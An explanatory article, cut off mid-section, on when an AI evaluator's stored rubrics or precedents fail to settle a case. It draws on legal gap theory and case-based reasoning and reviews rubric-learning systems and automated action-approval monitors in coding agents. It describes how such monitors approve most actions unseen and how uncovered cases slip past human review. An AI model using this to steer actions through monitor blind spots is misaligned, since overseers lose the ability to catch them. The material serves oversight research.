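# When an AI Evaluator's Stored Rubrics Do Not Cover a Case: Legal Precedent and Escalation to People

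## What makes a case new to an AI evaluator?

An AI evaluator is an AI system, usually a large language model, that judges the outputs or actions of another system. Developers turned to language models for this work because human judges are slow and costly and often disagree, while automatic metrics, which compare an output with a reference answer or a fixed rule, work poorly on open-ended tasks such as essays or advice. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C). The evaluator J receives x, the output or action to be judged, and C, the instructions and reference material that come with it. It returns a verdict ŷ, which can be a score, a preference between two candidates, or a written critique.

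Research groups and companies use such verdicts to rank models, filter machine-written training data, and train models by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that gets a higher reward. An evaluator can supply that number. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating criteria automatically, uses a simple scheme in which the evaluator marks each criterion 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The reward is the average mark, so an answer that meets seven criteria out of ten gets 0.7. Because there is no third mark, a criterion that does not fit the answer still gets a 1 or a 0, and the model learns from it. The use of rubrics in training is spreading. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical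 reports of several large models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, though the reports often document them only in part.

Evaluators also approve actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer. Coding agents used to ask their users before taking a risky step. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of these requests, many of them probably by reflex. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation of a similar feature, describes a second agent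 that approves or denies the first agent's requests to leave its restricted workspace. After a denial, the first agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask.

Escalating a case means passing it to a person instead of deciding it. In both of these products, the documented way for a case to reach a person is through a refusal. If the evaluator approves an action under criteria that do not really cover it, the action goes ahead and no one looks at it. Approvals are far more common than refusals. In a sample of internal traffic from March 2026, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of triggers for handing control back to a person: uncertainty above a threshold, novelty, high stakes, and a drift in the agent's behaviour over many small steps. Novelty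 is the hardest of these to turn into a working test, because someone first has to define what makes a case new.

### Rubrics and precedents

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging something, like the lists teachers use to grade essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives four properties of a good rubric. Its criteria are explicit, have a clear order or relation, are separate from one another, and can be checked by different evaluators with the same result. In the most fine-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. All four properties concern the criteria on the list, so a rubric can have them all and still omit something that matters.

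An evaluator may also keep decided cases. Its stored criteria are everything it retains from earlier judgements, whether as rubrics or decided cases, however they accumulated. Courts in England and the United States have long worked with precedents, which are decided cases, with their facts and outcomes, that bear on later cases. People consult their own past decisions too, but usually as a short cut, and they drop a decision once they think it was wrong. A court has less freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a binding precedent holds even if the later court believes the earlier one made a mistake, unless the later court has the power to overrule it.

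A rule such as "refund any customer who has a receipt" states its condition in advance, so whoever applies it only has to look for a receipt. Someone who decides by earlier cases has more to work out, because a decided case comes with all its facts and often without an exact statement of which ones mattered. In a famous example from the encyclopedia, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. A later court has to decide whether that decision was about drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure when its maker is careless. Some theorists think that precedents also lay down rules, only vaguer ones. But the later court can point to a difference between the two cases and decide the other way, which a plain rule does not allow.

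Research on AI and law, the field that builds formal models of legal reasoning, has a short vocabulary for this:

- A factor is a feature that is present or absent in a case and favours one outcome.
- A dimension is a feature with several possible values, ordered by how strongly they favour an outcome, such as the number of days since a deadline.
- To distinguish a precedent is to decline to follow it because the new case differs from it in a way that matters.

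### A refund desk

Suppose an online marketplace uses a customer service agent that proposes refunds and an evaluator that approves or refuses each one. The two factors that favour approval are an admission of fault by the seller and a receipt from the customer. The two that favour refusal are a missed return deadline and an earlier refund to the same customer. The evaluator has two decided cases on file. In the "late return" case, the seller admitted fault but the deadline had passed, and the marketplace approved the refund. In the "repeat customer" case, the customer had a receipt but had already received an earlier refund, and the marketplace refused.

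Four factors that are each present or absent make sixteen combinations, and the marketplace has ruled on two. Only some of the other fourteen are gaps, meaning cases that the stored criteria do not settle. Suppose the seller admits fault, the deadline has passed and the customer also has a receipt. Nobody has decided that combination, but it is the late return case with one more reason to approve, and a marketplace that approved the weaker request has little basis for refusing the stronger one. Formal tests of precedent make this reasoning exact, and by this reasoning alone the two decisions settle eight of the sixteen combinations. Whether an evaluator has seen a case before is therefore a poor guide to whether its criteria settle it.

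### Five kinds of gap

| Gap | Refund request | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known factors in a new combination | The seller admits fault; the customer has had an earlier refund | A ruling on which factor weighs more |
| A factor nobody has recorded | As in the repeat customer case, but the manufacturer has recalled the product | A ruling on whether the recall matters |
| Conflicting criteria | Written policy: approve with a receipt, refuse after the deadline. The customer has a receipt and is late | A ruling on which criterion prevails |
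| A criterion too vague to apply | The customer has a bank statement in place of a shop receipt | A ruling on what counts as a receipt |
| Missing facts | No delivery date on file, so nobody can tell whether the deadline has passed | The date |

Legal theorists, especially Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin in *Normative Systems* (1971), drew most of these distinctions long before language models existed. Chiassoni's *Legal Gaps* (2022) surveys their scheme and competing schemes.

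In the new combination, the evaluator knows all the facts and has seen each factor before. In the late return case, the seller's fault outweighed lateness, and in the repeat customer case, an earlier refund outweighed a receipt. Neither case involved a comparison between the seller's fault and an earlier refund. Searching the records won't produce that comparison, so somebody has to make it.

Alchourrón and Bulygin had a mechanical way to find such gaps in written rules, which Chiassoni illustrates with two tax norms: citizens must pay an income tax, and farmers must not. One lists every combination of the two properties and checks what the norms require for each. A citizen who does not farm pays, and a farmer who is not a citizen does not. Someone who is neither gets no answer, and a citizen who farms gets two opposite ones. The marketplace's written policy has the same faults. A customer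 without a receipt who is within the deadline gets no answer, while a late customer with a receipt gets two opposite ones. Anyone could find these faults before the first customer writes in, provided that somebody has settled the list of relevant properties. The result also depends on whom the rules are meant to cover. If the tax norms concern only people who are citizens or farmers, they have no gap, because a person who is neither is outside their scope. An evaluator must likewise choose whether to treat a request its rubrics do not answer as a gap or as outside its scope.

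Numerical scoring can hide a conflict between criteria. *RubricArmor* weights criteria equally, so a late customer with a receipt would pass one criterion and fail the other, for a score of 0.5. Yet perhaps nobody considered whether a receipt and a deadline deserve the same weight.

The recall is more awkward because the stored criteria do give an answer. The request matches the repeat customer case on all four recorded factors, so an evaluator that compares only those factors will refuse it. Chiassoni discusses a parallel case in which a criminal norm punishes assisted suicide with ten years in prison, but the legislature that wrote it probably never thought about therapeutic assisted suicide. The norm covers the therapeutic case but lacks a distinction that the legislature would probably have drawn had it considered the matter. Alchourrón and Bulygin called this an axiological gap, meaning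 a gap by the standard of some value. To repair it, someone first narrows the old norm to exclude the neglected case, then decides that case, which no norm now covers. In the marketplace, someone would first rule that the earlier refusal does not extend to recalled products, then decide what their buyers should get.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen denied that this is a gap, and held that judges who call it one simply dislike the answer the law gives. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio accepted that such gaps exist but generally left it to the legislature to fill them, while Alchourrón and Bulygin thought that judges could fill them and usually did. Kelsen's suspicion also applies to AI evaluators. Every request has countless unrecorded features, down to the colour of the packaging, and if an evaluator may depart from its criteria because of any of them, it will end up applying its own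 preferences.

Vagueness is a different problem, because everyone can read the bank statement and more facts about it will not show whether it is a receipt. Alchourrón and Bulygin called this a gap of recognition and the lack of a delivery date a gap of knowledge. Timoshina and Kraevsky (2021) explain in *Law and Logic* that legal presumptions can deal with missing knowledge, whereas a vague term needs a judge to fix its meaning or find an existing convention that does. Vague criteria are common in rubrics. Shan and Shao observe that criteria typically define what to evaluate but not how. For broad qualities such as helpfulness, they report only moderate agreement with human consensus, with a Kendall's tau of 0.3 to 0.4 (a measure of how far two rankings match, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). But a vague word does harm only where its readings lead to different verdicts.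 If the customer with the bank statement has also had an earlier refund, the repeat customer case leads to refusal whether or not the statement counts as a receipt, since a request without a receipt is even weaker.

The missing delivery date calls only for information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most court cases are of this type: the parties agree on the law and dispute what happened, and the judgment creates no precedent. The delivery date likewise settles one refund without binding later cases, and a warehouse clerk with no say over policy can supply it. Often no person is needed. You et al. contrast evaluators limited to the material they are given with evaluators that can open files, query databases or search the web before they decide. OpenAI's reviewer can make such checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. If the date cannot be recovered, a default can decide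 the case, just as a claimant who proves nothing loses in court. Where the marketplace has no default, somebody must make a policy decision about who bears the cost of the lost record.

The line between these gaps is open to dispute. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006), an article on Alchourrón and Bulygin's distinction, points out that they regarded vagueness as a kind of ignorance. If there is already a right answer about whether the bank statement is a receipt, and people just don't know it, then the case is not importantly different from the missing date. This is a fair objection to the theory. It matters less in practice, because an evaluator may be able to look up a delivery date in a log, but no log records whether a bank statement counts as a "receipt".

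Poggi (2022) argues in *Lacune e interpretazione giuridica in Normative systems* that interpretation helps determine which gap is present, a criticism that matters more in practice. Under the written refund policy, for example, a late customer with a bank statement meets two conflicting criteria if the statement counts as a receipt. If it doesn't count, the policy plainly rules out a refund. For a customer with a bank statement who is within the deadline, the first reading leads to approval and the second leaves no answer. An evaluator that decides what "receipt" means without saying so may therefore create a gap or hide one.

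### What an evaluator can detect from the inside

An evaluator can draw on its stored criteria, the case file, and any measure it has of its own confidence. In a new combination, it should find no precedent that forces an outcome, and in a conflict, it should find two criteria with opposite results. A vague criterion might produce different verdicts when the evaluator judges the same request several times, and missing facts might leave an empty field in the file. These are conjectures so far, and the signals may overlap. Many systems compare confidence with a threshold, but low confidence could come from any of the five gaps or from a difficult case that the criteria do settle. The recalled product may produce no signal, because the recorded factors match a precedent exactly and the evaluator may be quite sure of its refusal. It is therefore unclear whether an evaluator can detect these gaps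 from this information alone, and which signal detects which gap.

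## How does an evaluator's stock of criteria grow?

You et al. found that most agentic judges keep only a short working record during a single evaluation, and that few build up experience across cases. The legal compliance agent in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) can search 847 passages from thirteen legal instruments, but it stores no earlier cases. When it escalates, it returns and prints a record of the escalation without storing it. Even if a person then settles the question, the agent won't have that answer when the question comes up again.

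Evaluators that accumulate criteria derive them from experts' corrections, people's ratings of answers, or searches for faults that the current rubric would miss. The information they keep from these sources limits which gaps they could detect later.

### Learning from an expert's correction

In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models against China's content rules. Three other models independently judged whether each answer complied and whether it amounted to a refusal. Where the judges disagreed, at least two legal experts reviewed a sample of the verdicts together.

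Another model turns the experts' feedback into stored criteria. It receives the question, the answer, the judge's wrong verdict and the expert's comment. It uses these to write a general rule for similar cases and a worked example with the correct verdict and the reason for it. The system checks the rule for conflicts with existing rules, then adds it to the judge's guidelines. It stores the example in a separate memory of specific cases. Cui and colleagues do not explain how the conflict check works or how a judge finds the entries relevant to a new answer.

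In one case, a user asked how public relations teams could use false information to damage a reputation. The model under test declined to give instructions but explained how such campaigns work and how to respond to them. An expert objected to treating this as a refusal. Under the resulting rule, an answer that declines to give operational guidance but offers compliant analysis or defensive advice counts as a response.

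The judges also have a third memory, for borderline cases and conflicts between criteria. When an expert's only comment on another answer was "hard to say", the system stored the case there and wrote no rule or example. This keeps a useful record that an expert looked at the question and did not settle it. However, in the published design, resemblance to such an entry does not trigger escalation of a later case.

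Three legal experts labelled 249 held-out questions, and their majority vote served as the standard. A memory built from 50 pieces of feedback raised a single judge's accuracy from 94.4% to 95.6%. The change looks small because most answers complied. Recall, the share of actual violations that the judge catches, rose from 59.1% to 81.8%. These percentages imply that the sample had 22 violations and that the judge caught 13 without the memory and 18 with it, an encouraging gain but only five cases. They also imply that false alarms rose from five to seven. A panel of three judges with memory caught 21 violations, but Cui and colleagues report no results for a panel without memory, so the memory's share of that improvement is unknown.

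### Compressing preferences into a short list

Another source of criteria is preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one a person or a model preferred. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Auto-Rubric, in which a language model reads a pair and writes criteria that would explain the preference. A judge applies those criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the answer that was not preferred, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

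This produces many overlapping criteria, so the method next selects a varied subset. It converts each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and repeatedly picks the criterion that most increases a quantity called the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here E is the matrix whose columns are the vectors of the chosen criteria, n is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a fixed tolerance. The coding rate measures roughly how much space the vectors span. A paraphrase of an existing criterion has a vector that points in almost the same direction, so it adds very little to the rate. The method processed pairs in batches of ten and stopped after 70 pairs, when further criteria no longer raised the rate. It kept about 60 criteria, which a model organised under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity. The judge receives the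 same rubric with every case and does not see the original pairs.

On RewardBench2, a benchmark for judges, the rubric raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 74.4% to 80.9%. A specialised reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. The result held when Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with different samples of pairs.

Seventy pairs may be enough to find what people usually care about, but they are likely to miss rare considerations. If a consideration matters in one case out of 500, it has about a 13% chance of appearing at least once in 70 random cases. Product recalls could easily be that rare at a refund desk. Other methods deliberately filter out rare criteria. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) merged 3,151 candidate criteria from one dataset into 711. They kept only the 40 that had support from at least ten of the original candidates,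 then chose 20 of those.

Roy and colleagues also audited rubrics from other methods, including a 20-criterion rubric from Auto-Rubric. In the dataset they examined, an average of 0.6 of its criteria (3%) applied to each prompt, so at least 40% of the prompts had no applicable criterion. Yet judges using this rubric predicted human preferences with 68.7% accuracy across four datasets, slightly better than judges using any other rubric in the audit. On many prompts, the judges probably relied on their own general sense of quality, and a reader could not tell this from their verdicts.

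Xie and colleagues report much better coverage by their own measure. Under each of their five headings, the judge preferred one answer in 72% to 98% of test pairs. But this measures whether the judge expressed a preference, which a judge can do about "clarity" in almost any case.

### Revising the rubric and the cases together

In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a system that judges how human a chatbot's replies sound. It starts from 50 conversations with four replies each, all of which three experts had rated unanimously. A language model derives 18 criteria and a separate list of fatal faults from these ratings. A judge then applies the rubric to the same replies. Where the judge disagrees with the experts, the system looks for the causes and revises the rubric.

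To keep the rubric short, the system requires a deletion for every addition. To keep it general, the system sets aside the case that prompted an edit and keeps the edit only if it resolves other disagreements of the same type. This is a sensible protection against rules that fit only one case, but it also prevents a single unusual case from adding a criterion, whereas a single court case can set a precedent.

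Over ten rounds of revision, the judge's agreement with the experts on quality rose from 65.4% to 86.6%, measured on the replies that guided the revisions. The better test used 355 pairs of replies from new conversations, and the judge identified the better reply, or a tie, in 78% of them, compared with 58% for the best alternatives. Both tests excluded replies on which the experts disagreed, which made up 49% of the new replies.

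The system also changes the cases by writing new conversations aimed at weak points in the rubric. A diagnostic model then examines recurring failures. If an existing criterion explains the failure, the system automatically refines that criterion's wording. If no criterion explains it, people rate new examples and the system adds a criterion. If several criteria partly explain it, people also rate new examples, and the system redraws the boundaries between the criteria. Lin and colleagues report one cycle, which exposed weaknesses that would justify another revision. They have not yet reported results from a cycle in which new human ratings changed the rubric.

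### Searching for faults the rubric would miss

Developers can look for missing criteria before anyone uses a rubric, without waiting for failures to recur. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this that needs no human labels. For each task, a language model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's.

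The system then looks for gaps in this rubric. One model writes a deliberately bad answer whose faults the rubric may miss. A second model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists the defects. The system turns any defect that the rubric doesn't cover into a new criterion. It also generates an answer meant to satisfy every criterion and checks what that answer still lacks. At the refund desk, such a test might produce a refusal that follows the whole written policy but ignores a recall, and a reviewer without the policy might notice. Finally, the system removes misleading criteria, such as those that the weaker model's answers pass clearly more often than the stronger model's.

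Tkachenko and colleagues compared how the resulting scores and expert-written rubrics ranked answers on four benchmarks. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.408 after one round of additions and removals, and to 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. The deliberately bad answers contributed the largest single improvement, 0.026. Still, at a correlation of 0.428 the rankings differ a lot from the experts', and a reviewing model can only report faults it detects. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

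*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator learn from its own feedback while it works. The evaluator keeps a prompt of general lessons and uses it to write instructions for each new case. In the version that needs less computation, it updates the prompt only when swapping the order of the two answers changes its verdict. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8% on one benchmark and from 74.7% to 80.8% on another. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that this check misses verdicts that are consistent but wrong. For example, the evaluator would not update its prompt if it wrongly favored refusing a refund for a recalled product in both orders.

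### What a rule leaves out

Most of these systems keep general statements and discard the cases behind them. In the late return case from the refund desk, the marketplace approved a request in which the seller admitted fault and the customer had neither a receipt nor an earlier refund. A model asked to turn this decision into a rule might write, "Approve a late return if the seller admits fault." That rule would also cover customers who have a receipt or an earlier refund, unlike the customer in this case.

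| Request in which the seller admits fault | Late return case | Distilled rule |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Approve | Approve |
| Late, with a receipt | Approve | Approve |
| On time | Approve | No answer |
| On time, with a receipt | Approve | No answer |
| Late, with an earlier refund | Not settled | Approve |
| Late, with a receipt and an earlier refund | Not settled | Approve |

The case settles the on-time requests, which are stronger than the original, but not the two with an earlier refund, because nobody has weighed that factor against the seller's fault. An evaluator that has only the rule will see those two as routine approvals and have no reason to escalate them, since it cannot discover that the original customer had no earlier refund. If it then stores its approvals, later evaluators will find several decisions that seem to support the broader rule, although no person made them.

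A more careful drafter could add "unless the customer has had an earlier refund", but drafters can write exceptions only for facts they expect to matter. Nobody who summarised the repeat customer case would have thought to add "provided that the manufacturer has not recalled the product". The full file might at least show which product the customer bought and when, so a reviewer could later work out whether the refusal had anything to do with recalled goods.

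Storing an example next to the rule helps only if the example keeps enough facts. In Cui and colleagues' system, the example contains a summary of the question, the verdict and the reason for it. The example omits the answer itself, so it keeps only the features of the answer that a model included in the reason.

People can read and correct a short list of rules far more easily than thousands of files. Rules also keep irrelevant details from influencing the verdict.

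### What it costs to keep whole cases

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how past cases influence a model that decides refund and claim requests. They gave it a written policy, a request and three past cases, then changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of those cases. They chose 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under nine policies paraphrased from real ones.

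One customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update had removed an advertised feature. The policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours of play and left other requests to discretion. The three past cases involved the same complaint but weaker claims, including one made after 200 days and 120 hours of play. The model approved the request in none of six attempts when these cases were marked as denied, and in all six when they were marked as approved. If the records had been true, the approvals would have been a fair inference from weaker claims to a stronger one. But an error in a single record can spread to every similar request.

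Across all 65 requests, changing the decisions recorded in past cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. The facts of the past cases also affected approvals. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower with past cases that had strong claims than with those that had weak claims, perhaps because the new request looked poor by comparison. The drop was about as large for requests that human annotators would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3 points), so it did not simply correct lenient decisions.

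An evaluator that stores cases needs accurate records and careful retrieval, because the choice of cases can change the verdict. It also has to read more for every decision. Even with the facts available, a model may not use them to distinguish a precedent properly.

An evaluator can store both cases and rules and link them. *VERDICT* (2026), a system that predicts court judgments, stores past cases alongside short directives on how to interpret a statute. Each directive has a confidence value and links to its supporting precedents. When a directive seems too broad, the system or a reviewer can check what those precedents involved.

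### Recording that nothing applied

None of the five systems that build up criteria is designed to record, when it decides a case, that no stored item applied. GrowLoop comes closest, but it responds to failures that recur across cases, and it still scores the individual case that reveals a gap.

| System | What the judge uses | Closest thing to a record that nothing applied |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Rules, examples and borderline cases | An entry for a case the expert could not settle |
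| Auto-Rubric | The same rubric for every case | The share of test pairs on which a heading gave no preference |
| GrowLoop | The same rubric for every case | A recurring failure that no criterion explains, which goes to people |
| Rubricon | A rubric for that task, one criterion at a time | Uncovered defects in invented answers, found before use |
| Jwa and colleagues | Instructions written for that case | A verdict that changes when the answers swap places |

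A basic record would not be hard to add. The judge could mark each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and the system could flag any case where every criterion is marked "not applicable". Roy and colleagues' audit already measures something similar, though after the fact and as an average. The flag would catch a request that no rule covers, but it would miss the late customer with an earlier refund, because the distilled rule does apply to that request. To find that gap, the evaluator needs the facts of the original case and a way to compare them with the facts of the new one.

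## When does a past decision settle a new case?

The first philosophical problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for precedent is when two cases count as the same. Under the result model, which the philosopher John Horty introduced in 2004, a precedent settles a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one, even if the two cases differ.

Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning, and *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, 2025) illustrates it with bail. Suppose a judge has released a defendant who had strong community ties and was unlikely to reoffend, but had no history of appearing for trial. The judge should then also release a defendant who differs only in having such a history. The model identifies which decisions would be consistent with earlier ones; it does not predict what judges will do.

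### Cases described by factors

The simpler version of the model starts from a fixed list of factors, each of which favours one of two sides. It needs three definitions:

- A fact situation is the set of factors present in a dispute. Any factor outside the set counts as absent.
- A case is a fact situation together with its outcome.
- A case base is a finite set of cases.

Let X be the fact situation of a precedent that side s won, and Y the fact situation of a new case. Write for(X) for the factors in X that favour s, and against(X) for those that favour the other side. Then Y is at least as strong for s as X when

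for(X) ⊆ for(Y) and against(Y) ⊆ against(X)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the new case keeps everything that favoured the winner and adds nothing that favours the loser. Under the a fortiori constraint, a case base forces outcome s in Y if it contains at least one precedent that s won and Y is at least as strong for s as that precedent. If the case base forces neither outcome, the new case is undecided.

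At the refund desk, suppose the seller admits fault, the deadline has passed and the customer has had an earlier refund. Neither past case settles this request. The late return case does not require approval, because the earlier refund is a new factor against approving. The repeat customer case does not require refusal, because the seller had not admitted fault in that case.

The same test, applied to all sixteen combinations, gives this result:

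| Factors for approval | None against | Late | Earlier refund | Late and earlier refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undecided | Undecided | Refuse | Refuse |
| Receipt | Undecided | Undecided | Refuse | Refuse |
| Seller's fault | Approve | Approve | Undecided | Undecided |
| Seller's fault and receipt | Approve | Approve | Undecided | Undecided |

In four of the undecided requests, the seller was at fault but the customer had already had a refund. In the other four, neither is true. One of these comes from a customer who has a receipt, is on time and has never had a refund. Most people would approve that request at once, but the only approval on file involved a seller at fault, so under the model it does not establish that a receipt would have been enough. Someone has to approve one such request before the record can settle others like it.

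A precedent settles more new cases when the winner had little in its favour. It settles a new case only if that case has every factor that favoured the winner and none of the absent factors that would have favoured the loser. Each factor that must be present or absent is a condition, and each condition halves the number of combinations that the precedent settles. The late return case imposes two conditions, the seller's fault and no earlier refund, so it settles a quarter of the sixteen combinations. A precedent with ten conditions would settle about one combination in a thousand. An evaluator with a long list of factors will therefore learn more from a narrow win than from an easy one.

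Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives an example with a single precedent, in which a court held that an airline did not discriminate by refusing to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The animal was on a leash or in a cage, which favoured the passenger, but it posed a safety or hygiene risk, which favoured the airline. Another passenger now wants to board with a dog. The same two factors are present, but the dog is also an assistance animal, which is a new factor in the passenger's favour. The court may therefore decide for either side without contradicting the precedent.

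### Cases described by dimensions

Factors discard information. A return that is one day late and one that is 200 days late both count as "late", so a lenient decision about the first would force approval of the second. The later version of the model replaces factors with dimensions. A factor is a dimension with only two values. Each dimension's values are ranked by how much they favour one side, and the ranking for the other side is the exact reverse. A fact situation assigns a value to every dimension, and a new case is at least as strong for a side as the past case if its value on every dimension is at least as favourable to that side.

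In *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023) apply this version to web shops that may be fraudulent. They have built a simplified form of it into a system that helps analysts at a national police force. Their example has three precedents and four dimensions. A trustmark (registration with a company that vouches for shops) and a page of terms and conditions favour the shop. A fake payment option (a safe payment method that the shop displays but customers cannot use) and each additional complaint count against it.

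| Precedent | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Favourable |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 5 | Unfavourable |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Unfavourable |

Suppose a new shop matches precedent 1 except that it has 3 complaints instead of 10. It is equal on the first three dimensions and better on the fourth, so precedent 1 forces a favourable outcome. Precedents 2 and 3 could only force an unfavourable outcome, and they don't because the new shop has a trustmark and those shops had none.

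Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, no terms page, no fake payment option and 5 complaints. Precedent 1 would force a favourable outcome only if the new shop did at least as well as the shop in that precedent on every dimension. Precedent 2 or 3 would force an unfavourable outcome only if the new shop did at least as badly as the shop in that precedent on every dimension.

| Dimension | New shop | At least as favourable as precedent 1? | At least as unfavourable as precedent 2? | At least as unfavourable as precedent 3? |
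|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustmark | Yes | Yes (equal) | No | No |
| Terms page | No | No | Yes (equal) | Yes |
| Fake payment option | No | Yes | No | No |
| Complaints | 5 | Yes (5 against 10) | Yes (equal) | Yes (5 against 2) |
| Outcome forced? | | No | No | No |

Every comparison fails on at least one dimension, so the shop's case is undecided. Compared with precedent 1, the shop has half the complaints and no fake payment option, but the model has no way to weigh those advantages against the shop's missing terms page. The case would remain undecided even if the shop had no complaints.

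Similarity is therefore the wrong test. A shop identical to the one in precedent 1 except for having 11 complaints is undecided. Precedent 1 does settle the case of a shop with a trustmark, a terms page, no fake payment option and no complaints, even though that shop differs much more from the original. An evaluator that copies the outcome of the most similar precedent would probably treat the shop with 11 complaints as routine.

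The model also shows which cases an evaluator needs to keep. Once precedent 1 is on file, a favourable decision about the shop with 3 complaints adds nothing, because precedent 1 already settles every shop that decision could settle. Van Woerkom calls a case a "landmark" if the rest of the case base does not force its outcome, and proves that the landmarks alone force the same outcomes as the full case base. An evaluator could therefore compare new cases with the landmarks only. Deleting the other cases would be riskier, because someone may later add a dimension on which one of them matters.

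### When precedents contradict each other

A case base is consistent if no precedent in it forces the opposite outcome in another. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give a small inconsistent example about trade secrets:

| Dispute | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Took security measures | Plaintiff told outsiders; product open to reverse engineering | Plaintiff |
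| Second | Took security measures; defendant used deception | Product open to reverse engineering | Defendant |
| New | Took security measures; defendant used deception | Plaintiff told outsiders; product open to reverse engineering | ? |

The plaintiff won the first dispute, but the plaintiff in the second lost despite having a stronger case. The new dispute differs from the first only in the defendant's deception, which helps the plaintiff, so the first precedent requires a win for the plaintiff. It differs from the second only in that the plaintiff told outsiders, which helps the defendant, so the second precedent requires a win for the defendant.

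Van Woerkom proves that if every stored case has complete facts, the stored cases can require opposite decisions in a new case only when two of them already contradict each other. An evaluator's operator can therefore find every contradiction before such a dispute arises by comparing the stored cases in pairs. Two contradictory precedents cause conflicts only in the cases they both apply to, whereas in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

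Someone still has to resolve the conflict. For courts, Di Florio and colleagues formalise the principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Odekerken and colleagues instead keep contradictions out of the case base. An analyst may reject a forced outcome because an earlier decision was wrong, because the meaning of a dimension has shifted, or because the new shop is unusual. To keep the case base consistent, the analyst must then leave the new decision out, remove the precedents that force the other outcome, correct the recorded facts of those precedents, or correct the facts of the new case.

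Leaving the decision out is the easiest option but probably the worst for an automated evaluator, because the old precedents stay in force and the next identical shop will get the outcome the analyst just rejected.

### Undecided cases and low confidence

A program returns "undecided" when it has compared the new case with every precedent in the case base, on every dimension, and found that none of them forces an outcome. This involves no confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely a verdict is to be right. Two evaluators with the same precedents and facts must reach the same answer, and a clerk with the table of web shops could check it by hand.

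An evaluator's confidence about a case does not show whether past decisions settle it. The evaluator would probably be very confident about the customer with a receipt and nothing against them, even though that request is undecided. Undecided means only that no past decision settles the case, so an undecided case can still be easy. The evaluator might also hesitate over a customer who returns an item late but has a receipt and a seller who admits fault, since there are considerations on both sides, even though the late return case forces approval.

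Retraining an evaluator on more decisions may raise its confidence in one case and lower it in another. In the result model, by contrast, a new precedent never cancels an outcome that the case base already forces. A ruling that goes against the record can add a conflicting outcome, but it cannot make a settled case undecided. As rulings accumulate, the set of undecided cases can therefore shrink but not grow, provided that nobody removes precedents or changes the list of dimensions.

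In some domains, no finite set of past decisions can settle every new case. Van Woerkom proves this for judgements about the risk of reoffending, where more previous convictions favour a finding of high risk and greater age favours a finding of low risk. There could always be a new person who is older than everyone judged high-risk and has more convictions than everyone judged low-risk. No high-risk precedent settles this case, because the person is older, and no low-risk precedent does, because the person has more convictions. Human lifespans limit age, but the argument works for any two opposed quantities without a ceiling. At a refund desk, these could be the number of days since the deadline and the amount the customer has spent over the years.

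The result can still be wrong, even though it involves no probability. A person or model must first decide whether a shop's payment option is fake, and a mistake there can turn an undecided case into a forced one. The comparison also covers only the listed dimensions, so the buyer of the recalled product still gets a forced refusal.

### Why every factor needs a direction

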